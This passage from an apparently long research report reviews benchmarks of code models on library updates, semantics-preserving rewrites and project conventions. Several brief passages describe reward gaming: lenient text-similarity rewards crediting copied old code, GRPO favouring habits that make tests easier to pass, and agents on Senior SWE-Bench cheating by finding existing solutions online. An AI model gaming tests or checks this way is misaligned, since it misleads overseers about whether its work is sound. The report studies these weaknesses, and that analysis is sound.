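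The researchers also call the models "version-oblivious", because adding the version number to the prompt in the calling task hardly helped. For evolving PyTorch functions, it changed the scores of the three models in the table by between −0.1 and 1.6 points, or by 1.7 to 2.8 points with reasoning. But the version number could have corrected few errors, because even for evolving functions, at most 2.5% of answers named a function that exists only in another version. Most wrong answers named either the wrong function from the right version or a function that had never existed.

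In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could search the web while answering 16,444 PyTorch questions but never did. The instructions told it to output the missing code and "nothing else", which may have discouraged searching. The result also fits a more general problem, which is that nothing prompts a model to look up a function it is wrongly confident about.

### When the documentation contradicts memory

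Supplying the documentation helps only if the model follows it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023. The models' training data ends before then. Each prompt described a change and asked for an example of the new usage. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each answer adopted the change at least in part, and agreed with human judges 91.4% of the time. The researchers then ran the answers judged to adopt the change, using the exact library version.

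The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of all answers that both adopted the change and ran.

| Information in the prompt | Adopted the change | Ran, among those that adopted it | Adopted it and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 75% | 43% | 34% |
| Description and full documentation | 93% | 66% | 58% |
| The same, with instructions to reason and check the answer | 95% | 74% | 67% |

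Documentation made the largest difference. The models had the most trouble when a function kept its name but its parameters or behaviour changed, perhaps because a new parameter in a familiar call is harder to notice than a new name. With full documentation, they adopted 87% of these changes, and 58% of the answers that adopted them ran.

Models rarely went back to the old function. Under the best conditions, 195 of the 2,970 answers did not adopt the change. Of those 195, 16.4% used only the old function and 12.3% mixed old and new, together about 2% of all answers. Another 42.1% of the 195 ignored the requested change in some other way, and memory may have contributed to those too. For example, GPT-4o mini was asked to demonstrate NumPy's new `unique_values` function, but it called the older `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. That program still works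 in NumPy 2, so ignoring the documentation doesn't always break the code.

A much larger group, 781 answers, adopted the change but failed to run. About half of these failures came from misusing the updated function, most often with wrong parameters, and the rest were unrelated to the update. The adoption rate therefore overstates the models' reliability. All eleven models are from 2024 or earlier or build on models from that period, and most are small, so the study does not show how often the strongest models of 2026 ignore documentation.

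### Training a model to follow update notes

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used reinforcement learning to make models follow such notes more reliably. This report calls their approach the ReCode update-training method because an unrelated benchmark, also named ReCode, tests models on code rewritten without changing what it does.

In training, the model receives the name of a library, its new version, a note about one change and code written for the old version, and it has to rewrite the code for the new version. The researchers took the changes from the release notes of nine Python libraries, including pandas, NumPy and PyTorch. GPT-4 wrote the old and new code for each change, and five students with a background in software checked the results. This produced 1,786 examples.

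The reward has two parts:

format = +1 if the answer has the required layout, otherwise −1

correctness = −2 if the code is not valid Python, otherwise 3.5 × similarity − 1.5

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer edits would turn the model's code into the expected code. A perfect answer therefore earns 1 + 2 = 3. Unlike the verifiers in earlier sections, this one checks only syntax and text, without running the program.

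The Seaborn mistake shows how lenient this scoring is. The old call, with `bw=1.5`, is seven characters shorter than a corrected 54-character call with `bw_adjust=1.5`. If similarity is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the longer call's length, copying the old call unchanged gives a similarity of 0.87 and earns 1.55 of the 2 points for correctness. GRPO still gives a higher advantage to an attempt with the right parameter, but a group may contain no such attempt.

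A reward based on comparing text can also favour an update that changes the code's behaviour. One training example concerns NumPy's `cross` function, which is dropping support for two-dimensional vectors. The old code takes the cross product of [1, 2] and [3, 4] and returns the number −2. The new code appends a zero to each vector and returns the array [0, 0, −2]. A program that expects a number could fail after this update, and the reward would not reflect the failure.

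Partial credit for similarity still worked better than requiring an exact match. With GRPO, partial credit raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's test score by 7.4 points, compared with 1.1 points when an exact match was required. A likely reason is that often no attempt in a group matches exactly, which leaves GRPO little to compare.

### Results on invented updates

CodeUpdateArena is a benchmark of 670 programming tasks built around invented changes to 54 real Python functions. In one task, `math.degrees` gains a parameter that lets it convert gradians as well as radians. No model can have seen these changes in training, so the prompt always includes a note describing the change.

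The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each with GRPO and its variant DAPO, and with SFT on the same examples for comparison. HumanEval+ measures general coding skill using the 164 problems OpenAI wrote to evaluate Codex, plus additional tests.

| Model | Training | CodeUpdateArena, pass@1 | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SFT | 69.4 | 70.2 |
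| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GRPO | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DAPO | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | None | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | SFT | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | GRPO | 63.6 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | DAPO | 63.6 | 68.9 |

After training with DAPO, the small Qwen model scored higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (75.7%) and about the same as a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (78.2%).

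SFT damaged general skill much more than reinforcement learning did. After SFT, the Qwen model's HumanEval+ score fell by 13.9 points, based on the scores in the table, although the paper gives the drop as 11.7. After reinforcement learning, the same model's score fell by about two points, or three or four problems, which could be due to chance. SFT may have narrowed the models to rewriting old code, which would lower their scores on a test of writing new functions.

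### New facts or a new habit

The gain on CodeUpdateArena most plausibly came from the models learning to use the note in the prompt. It can't have come from memorised facts about the tested updates, because the researchers who made the test invented them. Better general programming is also an unlikely cause, since HumanEval+ scores fell slightly. Before training, for instance, the Qwen model didn't use the new option in `math.degrees` and wrote its own gradian conversion, with a wrong formula. After training, it called the updated function. On 20 extra questions that each involved several updates, its correct answers rose from 7 to 12 (35% to 60%).

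The models may also have learned facts about the libraries. They were trained on real changes to pandas and NumPy, but Wu, Yao and colleagues didn't test them on those libraries without a note, or test the effect of a misleading note. A model that has learned to rely on documentation might follow instructions for the wrong version more readily than before. Testing the model on the same pandas tasks with the right note, the wrong note and no note, before and after training, would help separate these possibilities. Higher scores without a note after training would suggest that the model had learned new facts. Larger losses with the wrong note would suggest that it had learned to follow notes even when they were wrong.

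Other researchers have tried to put the facts into the model's parameters, so that it needs no note. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) found that existing methods do not do this reliably, and warned that a model can pass the tests while avoiding the updated function. A newer method in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) solved 2.74 percentage points more CodeUpdateArena tasks than a common form of fine-tuning, so progress with this approach has been modest.

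### Agents that install the new version

An agent that can install the library can run its code and read the error instead of relying only on memory or notes. When Misra and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the error from a failed test and let it try again, its score rose from 48.5% to 63.4%. Agents that could already search the web also improved in eight of nine comparisons when they could run code. Some of the gain may come from tests with unusually helpful error messages. In the Seaborn example, the message includes the two correct parameter names, while the pandas `AttributeError` doesn't include `concat`.

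Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, tested newer agents on whole projects. Their benchmark, DepBench, has 203 tasks from real upgrades in which a bot changed the version number and people then had to repair the code. The researchers kept an upgrade only if all four of these checks came out as expected:

| State of the project | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Old version, original code and tests | Pass |
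| New version and new tests, no repair | Fail |
| New version, new tests and repair | Pass |
| Old version, new tests and repair | Fail |

The agents had an hour to upgrade the library and repair the code. They could read the library's documentation and run the project's existing tests, but could not see the new tests. GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot command-line program did best, solving 100 of 203 tasks (49.3%, 95% interval 42.5% to 56.1%). Claude Opus 4.8 solved at most 88 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 57. All ten combinations of model and harness failed on the same 65 tasks. Only ten tasks are in Python, and the best agents solved six of them, so the results are weak evidence about pandas or NumPy in particular.

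GPT-5.5 consulted documentation in 18 runs with Copilot and 97 with OpenAI's Codex program, yet solved almost the same number of tasks (100 and 99), so looking things up was not the main obstacle. The most common problem, found in 36.5% of failed runs, was that the agent fixed only some of the affected code. In 31.5%, the repaired program ran but behaved wrongly. For example, one upgrade changed a database engine so that adding 1 to the largest allowed integer causes an error, a change that an agent can miss if it only fixes code that no longer compiles.

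Some of the failures are debatable. In one task, a library for the code-hosting service GitLab changed the type of its IDs from `int` to `int64`. Two agents converted the IDs back to `int` in part of the program and failed the hidden tests, which required `int64` throughout. But the library's migration guide allows either solution. If other tests are equally strict, the scores understate how many upgrades would have worked in practice.

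Luo and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 written instructions to consult the migration guide, update affected code throughout the project and test the result. With these instructions, the model solved 15.0% more tasks with Copilot (about 115 in total) and 6.1% more with Codex (about 105).

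## Code rewritten without changing what it does

After a library update, the same line of code can behave differently. A semantics-preserving change is the reverse: the code looks different but behaves the same. This function adds up the prices in an order, taking 10 off every price above 100:

```python
def order_total(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > 100:
            total += price - 10
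        else:
            total += price
    return total
```

For prices of 50 and 120 it returns 160. So does this version:

```python
def order_total(a):
  b = 0

  i = 0
  while i < len(a):
    c = a[i]
    if not c > 100:
      b += c
    else:
      b += c - 10
    i += 1
  return b
```

The second version has new variable names, different spacing and a `while` loop in place of the `for` loop. Its two branches are also swapped, with `not` added to the condition. Other common rewrites turn `price > 100` into `100 < price` or insert dead code, which never has any effect.

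Some rewrites change what the code does in ways that are easy to miss. The `for` loop also works on a source that supplies prices one at a time, whereas the `while` loop needs a list whose length it can look up. Researchers therefore usually run both versions and compare the outputs, but this shows only that they agree on the inputs tried.

This kind of test can be run without knowing the correct answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that computes sines, which should give the same result for x and π − x. Similarly, a model that finds a bug in a function should still find it after the function is rewritten without changing what it does. These tests change the code a model reads and do not assess the style of the code it writes.

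### The ReCode robustness benchmark

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of this kind for code generation. It applies more than 30 kinds of rewrite to the short Python problems in MBPP and in HumanEval, OpenAI's test for Codex. It is unrelated to the ReCode update-training method.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | "string" becomes "chain" |
| Function name | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` |
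| Syntax | A `for` loop becomes a `while` loop |
| Format | Tabs replace spaces |

For syntax and format, the prompt includes the first half of a correct solution, and the model has to complete it.

Small changes could cause errors. Given a function called `remove_lowercase`, the model CodeGen-16B correctly kept only the capital letters of a string. When the name was changed to `removeLowercase`, with the same description and examples, the model converted the whole string to lower case.

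The benchmark uses three measures. Each problem has several rewritten versions, normally five for each kind of rewrite.

- Worst-case pass rate: the share of problems that the model solves in every rewritten version.
- Relative drop: (ordinary pass rate − worst-case pass rate) / ordinary pass rate.
- Share changed: the share of problems whose result changes in either direction. A problem counts if the model solves the original but fails any rewritten version, or fails the original but solves any rewritten version.

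Suppose a model solves 63 of 100 problems in their original form, and 52 of the 100 in every rewritten version. The relative drop is (0.63 − 0.52) / 0.63, or about 17%. The share changed can be larger. If 15 of the 63 fail in some version, 48 remain, so the other 4 of the 52 are problems the model failed originally but solved in every rewritten version. If the model also solved 5 more of its original failures in some versions but not all, the share changed is (15 + 4 + 5) / 100 = 24%.

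If a model's answers vary at random, its worst-case rate falls even when rewriting the code has no effect. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt would succeed on all of five attempts only 59% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues avoided this by having the models always choose the most probable next token. Tests of models that sample their answers need a comparison with repeated attempts at the unchanged prompt.

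CodeGen-16B, in a version specialised in Python, had the highest ordinary pass rates. The table gives its ordinary and worst-case pass rates in percent, followed by the relative drop:

| Change | HumanEval | Drop | MBPP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 30.5 → 12.8 | 58% | 40.7 → 16.3 | 60% |
| Function name | 30.5 → 21.3 | 30% | 40.7 → 27.9 | 31% |
| Syntax | 54.9 → 15.9 | 71% | 57.1 → 3.8 | 93% |
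| Format | 54.9 → 35.4 | 36% | 57.1 → 40.3 | 29% |

The syntax group combines six kinds of rewrite with five versions each, so a model had to solve up to 30 versions of a problem to get credit for it. The 93% drop therefore doesn't mean that converting one loop makes nearly every answer wrong.

Larger models had better worst-case pass rates, but more of their results changed. A model that solves more problems has more passing results that can turn into failures. Between the 2-billion and 16-billion-parameter versions of the Python-specialised CodeGen, the average worst-case pass rate rose from 17.4% to 21.7%, and the average share of results that changed rose from 27.9% to 35.9%.

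All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, and they cover only Python. Asgari and colleagues, who reviewed 45 studies of code models, recommend extending such tests to more languages, including JavaScript, C#, PHP, Go and Rust, and testing code generation more often.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also predict a program's output correctly without following what the program does. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to predict the outputs of 479 contest programs and explain their reasoning. Human experts then judged the explanations given for the correct predictions.

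One program joins the first letters of "an" and "apple" and checks whether the result is "a". They form "aa", so the program returns `False`. CodeGemma predicted `False`, but its explanation, that both words' first letters match the string, implies `True`. A model has a good chance of guessing correctly when only two answers are possible.

| Model | Correct predictions | Share of these with flawed reasoning |
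|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 62% | 13% |
| SemCoder (7B) | 48% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 41% | 61% |
| Mistral (7B) | 32% | 50% |

SemCoder's developers trained it to describe a program's execution step by step, which may explain its good result. But a model's written explanation may not show how it reached its answer, so these figures measure the quality of the explanations more directly than that of the reasoning.

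The researchers then rewrote the programs in five ways, and average accuracy changed little. Renaming variables left Qwen2.5-Coder's score at 62%, while swapping branches lowered it to 55%. But renaming changed many individual answers. The model answered correctly for 83% of the programs in either the original or a renamed version, so renaming had corrected its answer for about 21% of them. Since the average stayed the same, renaming must also have made some correct answers wrong.

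Across all five kinds of rewrite, Qwen2.5-Coder made a correct prediction for at least one version of 93% of the programs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska take the rise from 62% to 93% as evidence that the model relied on surface features. The rise probably overstates the effect, because each rewritten program gave the model another chance. The model could also revise a wrong prediction after feedback, for up to five rounds. Testing it on the unchanged programs the same number of times would have shown how much of the rise came from extra attempts.

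A 2026 revision of the paper added GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which gave the most accurate predictions and the best explanations. It also reports drops of up to 70% for the strongest closed models after rewriting, but not how many programs each rewrite applied to. A loop rewrite can't apply to a program without a suitable loop, and counting such programs as failures would produce a large drop by itself.

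### Tests of reasoning models

Another 2026 experiment found a much smaller effect for Gemini 3 Pro. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions. In one version of the test they changed the syntax, for instance by converting loops and inserting dead code. In another they replaced every name with one drawn from 50 real Python projects, so the new names were common but usually out of place. These are the percentages of outputs predicted correctly:

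| Model | Original | Changed syntax | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| OpenCodeReasoning Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |

GPT-5.2 lost about 23 points, while the smaller and older GPT-5 Nano lost between three and nine. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it more robust.

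Other results in the paper suggest that rewriting did not cause GPT-5.2's drop. The researchers also ran the original functions with a longer prompt that told the model to track types and consider errors. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on new ones. It had also scored about 76% on code with changed syntax and code with new names, so all of these results were similar except the 99% on the published test with the published prompt.

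GPT-5.2 may have memorised some of the published answers, since CRUXEval has been public since 2024. But it should usually still give a memorised answer after a small change of prompt, so it is at least as plausible that the model worked through the tests differently. The researchers used the default settings for the closed models, and their prompts forbade any output besides the answer. If GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering in some runs and not in others, its scores would differ for reasons unrelated to the code's appearance. Repeating all the conditions with a fixed amount of reasoning would help settle the question.

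The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. The small DeepSeek models learned to reason by imitating a larger model, and the developers of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have not released versions from before reinforcement learning for comparison.

Artificial rewrites may also be too easy for agents. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) argues that renaming and dead code often leave recognisable patterns, which an agent can remove before analysing the program. Its tests instead use changes modelled on real commits, the edits developers save to a project's history, and these confused agents looking for security weaknesses. The finding concerns code analysis, so an agent that misreads a program this way could still write good code from a clear description.

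### What the model represents

If a model recognises what a variable does, renaming the variable should not remove that information. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) looked for this information inside five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using eleven variable roles from research on how people understand programs. In the rewritten order function, `b` is a gatherer, which accumulates values, and `i` is a stepper, which moves through a predictable sequence.

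The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable's role from the model's internal numbers. They measured accuracy as the chance that a probe scores a variable with the role higher than one without it, so guessing would give 50%. The probes averaged about 91% on the main test, which covered C, C++, JavaScript and Python.

On a smaller set of examples, replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered this figure by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%. A classifier that saw only the variable's name fell from 60% to 49%, so the new names had removed the clue. Other names and comments stayed in place and could still have helped the probes.

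A harder test used code edited so that the variable no longer had its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of cases. But when used as yes-or-no classifiers, they still detected the old role in 68% to 71% of the edited programs. They may have responded partly to code that typically surrounds a role, and not only to what the variable does.

Information inside a model doesn't necessarily affect its output. Vasson and colleagues altered the internal numbers associated with a role while the models wrote code. This often changed the role but also broke the program. In Gemma 3 12B, removing a role's direction eliminated the role in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of the resulting programs passed their tests. Changes in random directions removed the role and left a working program about as often. The study therefore suggests that models retain much of the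 information about a variable's role after the variable is renamed, but it doesn't show that they use this information when they write code.

### Names that would mislead people too

Some sensitivity to names is reasonable, because programmers choose names to tell readers what the code does. Renaming `total` to `b` removes that information, and renaming it to `filename` misleads the reader. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite a 2019 study by Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, who found that people take longer to understand code with shorter names.

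Some rewritten descriptions in the ReCode benchmark would confuse people as well as models. One asks for words which "equal at least 4 character long in a chain". Five people familiar with Python rated how natural the prompts were, from 0 to 1. The originals averaged 0.92 and the rewritten ones 0.75 to 0.80, a drop due mainly to typing errors. For about a tenth of the pairs, most raters did not think the rewrite exactly preserved the meaning. Some of the models' failures were therefore reasonable responses to flawed instructions.

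The objection is much weaker for changes to spacing and line breaks, which remove no information about what the code does. After formatting changes, CodeGen-16B's worst-case pass rate was still 29% to 36% below its ordinary rate. The objection also doesn't explain most of the errors in the 2026 tests. Gemini 3 Pro lost 0.9 points with new names and 3.5 with changed syntax, while GPT-5 Nano lost 3.3 with new names and 9.3 with changed syntax.

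Changed variable names may slow programmers down, but with enough time they can still trace a ten-line function correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 98.4% shows that a model can nearly always do so too. To set a fair standard, researchers would need to give programmers the same rewritten tasks and record both errors and time, which none of these experiments did. Until someone does, a drop in a model's score after a change of format is better evidence of a fault than a drop after a change of names.

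### Training on equivalent programs

Developers can try to reduce this sensitivity by training on rewritten code. An early attempt, *CodeFort* (2024), fine-tuned CodeGen models on examples rewritten with the ReCode benchmark's methods. *SEMREP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to write the equivalent programs itself.

SemRep trains in two stages, both with GRPO. In the first, the model receives a program and has to write a different one that does the same thing. Its reward is

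reward = α × (the program compiles) + β × (its outputs match the original's)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and α and β set the weights. The verifier compares outputs only on the available tests. It rejects exact copies, which would otherwise earn full marks, but accepts programs with nothing new except names or comments. In the second stage, the model learns to carry out requested edits, and the reward adds a third term for passing the tests of the requested change.

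The researchers also have the trained model rewrite code before editing it. In one example, a user wanted several language-model calls to run at the same time. SemRep first moved the code for a single call into a helper function, without changing the program's behaviour. It then edited the code to run the helper for all the models at once and keep the results in their original order. A direct edit returned the results in order of completion, so they no longer matched the list of models.

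Li and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model already trained with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another copy only on edits, for the same total number of steps. To test robustness, they then used ReCode's methods to change the descriptions, syntax and format of real editing requests. Consistency is the share of tasks whose test results stayed the same after rewriting.

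| Model | Solved, original | Solved, rewritten | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| QwQ-32B trained only on edits | 53.7% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
| o4-mini | 57.4% | 53.7% | 83.3% |
| SemRep | 57.4% | 53.7% | 88.9% |

SemRep's consistency was 13.9 points higher than that of the copy trained only on edits. The paper reports this improvement as 6.7%, but that figure matches the relative difference between SemRep and o4-mini (88.9 / 83.3 = 1.067). The percentages correspond to 108 tasks, so 13.9 points equal 15 tasks. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 24 points, so a real gain is likely, but its size is uncertain.

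Consistency also counts tasks that a model fails in the same way before and after rewriting. SemRep's individual results were steadier, but the share of tasks it solved still fell by 3.7 points after rewriting, exactly as much as for the original QwQ-32B and o4-mini.

Rewriting code before an edit may account for some of the consistency, because it could turn an unusual program back into a familiar one. Li and colleagues mention this possibility alongside the effect of training, but their robustness test doesn't separate the two. The comparison suggests that more reinforcement learning on edits isn't enough by itself, since the copy trained that way was no more consistent than the original model. Both QwQ-32B and o4-mini date from 2025, so these results don't show how much the strongest models of late 2026 would gain.

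## The model's default choices and the project's own conventions

The rewriting tests varied the style of the code a model reads. The code a model writes also has a style, a language and a set of libraries, and users often specify none of them. The model has to choose them itself in a new project, but in an existing one it has to identify the choices other programmers have already made.

### Python by default

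In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (March 2025), Twist, Harman and colleagues asked eight models for the initial code of five projects poorly suited to Python. The projects included a low-latency trading platform and a library for running tasks in parallel, for which programmers would normally choose a faster compiled language such as C++ or Rust. The prompts named no language, and each model answered 100 times per project. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust.

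The researchers also asked the models to rank the best languages for each project. The rankings poorly predicted which languages the models then used. A model could recommend one language and write in another, so ignorance of the alternatives can't fully explain the preference for Python.

A request for initial code might suggest a quick prototype, for which Python is a sensible choice even if the finished product needs a faster language. The study also describes an earlier generation of models rather than the agents of late 2026, since all eight models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B, date from 2024 or earlier.

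### Familiar libraries and home-made ones

Twist and colleagues gave models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an outside library, but didn't specify which. NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. This isn't necessarily a mistake, and the models had to import some outside library, but less strict prompts produced similar preferences. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks.

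Popularity can't be the only influence on which library a model chooses. When Twist and colleagues asked for a deep learning project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch every time, while GPT-4o mini used TensorFlow in 97% of its answers. The two models' developers could draw on much the same public code, so the difference probably comes from how they selected their data or from later training. For a database project, however, all eight models used the library SQLAlchemy at least 99% of the time.

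More recent agents often write their own code where a programmer might install a product. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools. Custom code was the most common choice overall and appeared in 12 of 20 categories. When asked for feature flags, which switch a feature on for only some users, the agent built its own system instead of recommending the commercial service LaunchDarkly.

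Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a smaller follow-up with Claude Fable 5, also covered 20 categories, using four new projects with three runs each. The model chose Stripe for every payment system, but in 13 of the 20 categories its most common choice depended on the technologies already in the project. Some of that variation is unavoidable, because a JavaScript database library doesn't work in a Python program. All 16 of the caches the model wrote itself came with a note naming Redis, the usual product, as a later replacement, so unfamiliarity with Redis doesn't explain the choice.

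Custom code does little harm in a new project. In an old one, it may duplicate a function that the project already has.

### What tests miss

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a task from a C++ project in which the model had to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to the error stream, which C++ programmers can also reach directly as `std::cerr`. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code of this form:

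```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

The project's maintainer wanted this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so both pass a test that compares the printed output. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first version will send half of each message to the file and half to the screen.

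A reward based on such tests gives both versions a 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. The same is true of clear and unclear variable names, one long function and four short ones, or a call to an existing helper and a fresh copy of it. Tests restrict names only when they call a function by name, and that restriction is sometimes too tight. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from real projects can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change.

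Equal rewards for two passing programs don't guarantee that training leaves style alone. GRPO makes everything in a passing program more probable, including habits that had nothing to do with passing. For all the attempts in a group that share a habit, the average advantage is

(pass rate with the habit − pass rate of the whole group) / std(R)

Suppose a new feature needs a small change to a helper function that other code also uses. In a group of eight attempts, five edit a copy of the helper, and four of these pass. The other three edit the helper itself; one passes, and two fail because they break existing features. The group's pass rate is 5/8 = 62.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.484. The average advantage is (0.80 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.36 for copying and (0.333 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −0.60 for editing the shared helper. The training update therefore favours copying, although nobody intended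 to reward it. If both approaches passed equally often, both average advantages would be zero.

The numbers are invented, and copying may not be safer in real training tasks. The example shows only that training with a test-based reward can give a model a bad habit if that habit makes the tests easier to pass.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

Researchers can measure how often working patches fall short in other ways by having the people who run the projects review them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first did a small study in which its own staff reviewed one model's patches for 18 tasks. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by five models for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Merging a PR (pull request) means accepting a proposed change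 to a project. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. After this correction, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points lower without it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

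Besides poor style, reviewers could reject a patch because it didn't really fix the issue or because it broke other code, and better tests would catch some of those last two faults. The mix of reasons varied between models. Reviewers approved Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of Opus 4's failures came from poor code quality alone and fewer from failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

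Reviewers ignored missing tests, which helped the models because a real project would usually require tests. But the models had only one attempt, which hurt them because a human contributor can respond to comments and try again. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that agents' pull requests succeeded when the agents acted on reviewers' comments until the code met the reviewers' expectations. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in its study dates from 2025.

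### Scores for taste

Senior SWE-Bench gives each model two scores on its 100 tasks. The basic score is the share of tasks for which the code behaves correctly. For the "tasteful" score, the code must also avoid bloat and fit the existing project's practices, and language models judge those added requirements. Snorkel AI, which made the benchmark, sells data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still have something to learn.

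The first two columns of scores come from Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, and the last from an update three weeks later:

| Model | Basic, 7 July | Tasteful, 7 July | Tasteful, 30 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 29.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 30.5% |

On 7 July, GPT-5.5 wrote working code for more tasks than Fable 5, but only 28% of its working solutions also counted as tasteful, compared with 63% of Fable 5's. A developer who cared about maintenance would have picked Fable 5, even though GPT-5.5 was the better choice on tests alone.

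By 30 July, Fable 5's lead in taste had shrunk from 13 points to 5. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) lists several changes made at once. Each model now had three trials per task and ran at several levels of reasoning effort. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, replaced a single one, and their scores were averaged. The leaderboard excludes tasks where an agent successfully cheated, for example by finding an existing solution online. It now covered 95 tasks instead of 88, because a task with three trials is more likely to have at least one without successful cheating.

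The additional tasks can't explain GPT-5.5's rise. Its first score corresponds to 14 of 88 tasks, so even if it had solved all seven extra tasks tastefully, it would have reached only 21 of 95, or 22%. Chance is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rise of 13.6 points is a little more than twice the standard error, which is about 6 points if the two results are treated as independent. The main remaining explanations are the change of judges and the reasoning effort. The new panel lowered scores by about 4% on average, but it could still have scored GPT-5.5 higher than the first judge did. The July 30 list shows GPT-5.5 at its extra-high reasoning setting, and more effort may have given it time to study the project.

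A single taste score is therefore an unreliable basis for ranking models. The gap between working and tasteful code remained after the changes. Claude Opus 5, which joined the leaderboard in the update, had a basic score of 62.1% and a tasteful score of 34.7%. It tied with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on taste, with 33 tasks each, but all three succeeded on only 13 of the same tasks, and at least one succeeded on 55.

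### Rules written by maintainers

FrontierCode, by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses specific rules instead of general taste. More than 20 maintainers wrote the original 150 tasks for projects they run, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and non-blockers, such as readability. The rule about multi-line warnings in the C++ project is a blocker.

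A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Lu and colleagues use several kinds of check:

| Check | How it works |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Run the benchmark's tests on the patched project |
| The model's own tests | Run them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limit which files may change and by how many lines |
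| Cleanliness | Run the project's build and formatting commands |
| Code quality | Have a language model compare the patch with a written rule |

The quality checks include what Anthropic calls "prohibited implementation patterns" in its June system card. These checks are narrower than a general judgment of taste because the judge only has to decide whether the patch breaks a stated rule. The agent receives the project's general guidelines on testing and formatting but has to infer many of the more specific conventions from the code.

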